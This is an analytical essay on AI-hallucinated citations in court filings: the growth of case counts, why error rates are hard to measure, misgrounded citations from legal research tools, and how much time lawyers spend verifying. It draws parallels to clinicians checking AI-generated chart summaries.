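Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, has collected court decisions about AI-fabricated material since 2025. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports a total of 2,334 cases in late November. *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (eDiscovery Today, 2025) reports 149 in June 2025 and 690 that December.

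Many of the people who filed the material were not lawyers. The legal data company Vaquill AI downloaded the database in October 2026 and counted 1,492 US entries, 885 involving people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers. Only 117 of the lawyers' entries identified the AI tool, and roughly 30 to 40 of those named a product sold to lawyers.

The number of new cases has fallen during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin attributes this largely to better AI models and tools. If he is right, lawyers may be checking no more than before and receiving fewer false citations. The latest figures could also rise if he finds more decisions from those months.

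Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, can't be used to calculate how often lawyers check the citations AI tools give them. It is limited mainly to decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated content, so it leaves out lawyers who find a fake case before filing and those whose fake cases nobody notices.

The number of cases in the database doesn't show how often lawyers miss false citations, because it also depends on how often courts detect them. Suppose 100,000 draft filings prepared with AI contain a false citation. If lawyers miss 10% of these and courts detect 10% of those that lawyers miss, the database gains 1,000 cases. It also gains 1,000 if lawyers miss 50% and courts detect 2%.

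*AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by Clio, a company that sells software to law firms, compares an earlier count of about 955 US cases with documented hallucinations to the roughly 40 million US court cases filed since January 2023, and gets a rate of one per 41,000 cases. But the 40 million include cases in which nobody used AI, so the rate mostly reflects how rare documented hallucinations are across all court cases. Clio acknowledges that the true number of hallucinations is almost certainly higher because some go unnoticed.

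Charlotin himself thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered, which is a fair view of whether fake citations are overwhelming the courts. But the number of cases doesn't show how many of the lawyers who get a citation from an AI tool read the case it cites.

### Real cases that do not support the claim

Legal research companies have tried to stop their AI models from inventing cases by having them retrieve and link to real documents. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three such products with just over 200 legal questions between March and May 2024. LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI each gave false or misleading information in more than a sixth of their answers, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research did so in a third.

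The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported it. They called the second fault misgrounding. An answer can be legally correct and still be misgrounded. Some of the quotations in Lacey, for example, stated a sound principle in words the cited court had never written.

In one example, a user asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The software named a real case that another judge had decided. A lawyer who only confirmed that the case existed would have missed the error. In another example, Westlaw's tool cited a Supreme Court decision for a rule about repaying fraudulent loans, although the Court had decided the opposite.

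LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations. Magesh and colleagues point out that this could be true only in the narrow sense that the links led to real documents. They think errors backed by real citations may be more dangerous than invented cases because such errors are harder to spot. To find them, a lawyer has to open the source, understand it, judge its authority and compare it with the claim.

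In numerous answers, Westlaw's tool relied on an overruled or reversed case without citing it, which left no link to open. The researchers suspect that the software suppressed citations to cases marked as bad law, which would remove links from the claims most likely to be false. A chart summary tool could have a similar fault if its developers hid weak citations but left in the statements that relied on them.

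These error rates are old, since LexisNexis released a new version of its product soon after the tests and models have improved greatly since. The study also measured the tools rather than the lawyers, so the rates of 17% and 33% are how often a careful reader would have had an error to find. But the type of error still matters. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) cites a federal appeals court that observed in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law.

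*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026), from Free Law Project, a non-profit that publishes court records, explains which check catches which mistake. The first two columns below follow it, and the third gives the nearest equivalent in a chart summary.

| Mistake in a brief | What exposes it | Equivalent in a chart summary |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | A citation lookup | The cited note does not exist |
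| The case does not support the point | A careful reading of the case | The note does not support the statement |
| A later court has overturned the case | A citator, a service that tracks what later courts did with a decision | A later note has corrected or replaced the cited one |
| The brief drops a strong argument | A lawyer who knows the client and the case | The summary omits something important |

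The first mistake should be rare in chart summaries, because the software can build its links from notes that are in the record. This makes the legal cases look worse than the medical ones, but it also makes a working link weak reassurance. The third row is a particular problem in medicine, because a clinician who opens an old note may have no warning that a newer one contradicts it, while a lawyer can pay for a citator.

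### Trials, surveys and click counts

In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, a randomized trial by Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2025), upper-level law students completed six legal tasks with Vincent AI, which retrieves legal sources, with OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model, or without AI. Both tools improved the quality of the work and, on most tasks, significantly raised productivity, by about 38% to 115% with Vincent AI and 34% to 140% with o1-preview.

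Students who used o1-preview left some of its hallucinations in their work. Work done with Vincent AI contained roughly as many hallucinations as work done without AI. The tool may have made few errors, or the students may have caught them. As with the residents' edited drafts at NYU, the finished work doesn't show which.

The surveys Hicks cites measure AI use rather than citation checking. A Law360 Pulse survey in the summer of 2026 found that 96% of summer associates were using AI in their jobs, up from 80% in 2025. A survey of how often the same people read the cited cases would have the same weakness as the clinician surveys, but to a greater degree, because a lawyer who admits to not checking is admitting to a breach of duty.

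Click logs would be better evidence. Westlaw and LexisNexis run both the AI tools and the libraries that the links lead to, so they are well placed to count how often lawyers open a cited case and how long it stays open. As of early December 2026, no legal research company appears to have published such a count. If the company also logged ordinary searches, the count would miss only lawyers who read the case on another service.

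For now, the sworn statements in Lacey are among the most detailed accounts of what lawyers actually checked. They come from three people in one case, all of whom had an interest in seeming careful. Still, the associate's account is believable because the associate admitted verifying the cases they had found but trusting the ones they had been given. Clinicians may well treat a summary the same way, checking the parts they added and accepting the parts that were already there.

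Instructions did not prevent the failure. The senior partner had read the California State Bar's guidance on AI before he sent the outline, and knew he had a duty to double-check sources. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* observes that the wider problem has persisted despite judges' orders, formal ethics opinions and training courses. Some courts are now making the duty more explicit. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a change to court rules that requires filings to include verification that the cited authorities exist and are cited accurately. Such a rule may make more lawyers check, but a signed certificate, like a signed brief, does not prove that the lawyer read the sources.

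### Whether checking cancels the time saved

In *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), legal scholar Joshua Yuvaraj argues that AI may save lawyers much less time than its supporters expect. According to Yuvaraj, AI models have no dependable connection to reality and don't show how they reached an answer, yet lawyers have overriding duties to be honest and not to mislead the court. Yuvaraj concludes that the more work lawyers hand to AI, the more they must verify by hand, so the net benefit will often be negligible.

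Suppose, for example, that AI saves a lawyer three hours on a brief with 27 citations, the number in Lacey. If each citation takes five minutes to check, checking them all takes two hours and 15 minutes, which leaves 45 minutes saved. At ten minutes each, checking takes four and a half hours, so the lawyer would have finished sooner without AI.

Part of the time AI seems to save comes from skipping reading that lawyers still need to do. Lawyers who research a brief by hand read the cases as they find them. If AI gives them a finished list instead, they have to read those cases afterward to verify the citations. AI can still save time on searching and drafting, which may be substantial.

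The trial with law students partly answers Yuvaraj, because the students became more productive and their work with Vincent AI had no more hallucinations than usual. Duke's trial of Scout does too, since its 37.6% time saving included whatever checking the participants did. But participants in both trials decided for themselves how much to check, whereas Yuvaraj's argument is about how much time lawyers would still save if they fully met their duty to check.

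By Duke's figures, Scout saved an average of 3.64 minutes per case, and the outputs that reviewers examined by hand averaged 37 claims. As a rough estimate, assuming each check takes ten seconds, the time saved would cover about 22 more checks. If participants had already checked fewer than 15 of the 37 claims, checking the rest would have used up all the time saved.

The result depends heavily on the assumption of ten seconds per claim. A clinician who can see a highlighted sentence beside the statement may need only three. At that rate, checking all 37 claims would take just under two minutes and leave about half of the time saving. Yuvaraj's argument is therefore weaker where sources are short and links are precise. A court decision can run to dozens of pages, and the lawyer may have to understand most of it, while many chart statements are based on a single line.

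Rough drafts need checking too, because an error in one matters as much as any other once someone copies it into a finished document. In Lacey, Ellis George argued that the senior partner had described his outline as "not intended to be a guide". His colleagues used its citations anyway.

A hospital could also let clinicians check only part of each summary, focusing on the statements that could do the most harm. This would keep much of the time saved, but it conflicts with the position of the regulators and hospitals that rely on clinicians to verify the whole summary. If summaries save the expected time only because clinicians skip most of the links, a hospital can't count on full verification as a safeguard and still expect to save that much time.

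### The second reader

Opposing lawyers have every reason to look for mistakes in a brief, a protection that chart summaries often lack. LexBlog's *What AI hallucinations in law actually are* argues that the duty of competence requires lawyers to verify the law cited against them. In a New York foreclosure appeal described in NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*, the plaintiff's lawyer discovered that the defendant's opening brief cited six nonexistent cases. The defendant's appeal papers eventually contained 23 fake citations.

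This protection is imperfect. In Lacey, both sides filed at the same time and neither could reply, so State Farm's lawyers had no formal opportunity to point out the errors. That left only Wilner to catch them, and his first review found two of the errors. He wrote that the false material had nearly ended up in a judicial order.

A clinician who reads a chart summary before a visit may be the only person who sees it. If an error in it leads them to prescribe the wrong dose, a pharmacist may question the prescription but may not know that a summary was involved. A missed diagnosis or an outdated allergy may produce no order to question. Medicine also has no equivalent of the published court decision, so a hospital will usually learn of an error only if a clinician notices and reports it.

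Clinicians also have less time. The lawyers in Lacey had the outline for about five days before the deadline and still did not check it, although the senior partner was busy with another trial. We cannot estimate from their failure how often a clinician with a few minutes per patient would open a source link. But the case shows that professional liability, good intentions and several reviewers are not enough to ensure that citations are checked when each reviewer assumes another has done it.

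The same thing could happen on a ward. Suppose a resident copies two sentences from an AI summary into an admission note, and a specialist and a discharging doctor later rely on that note. The copied text may have lost its source links, and the two doctors will see a note signed by a colleague. They would have no more reason to suspect AI than the lawyers at K&L Gates did. A hospital could reduce the risk by keeping the links and an AI label attached to copied text, so that later readers could at least see where it came from.
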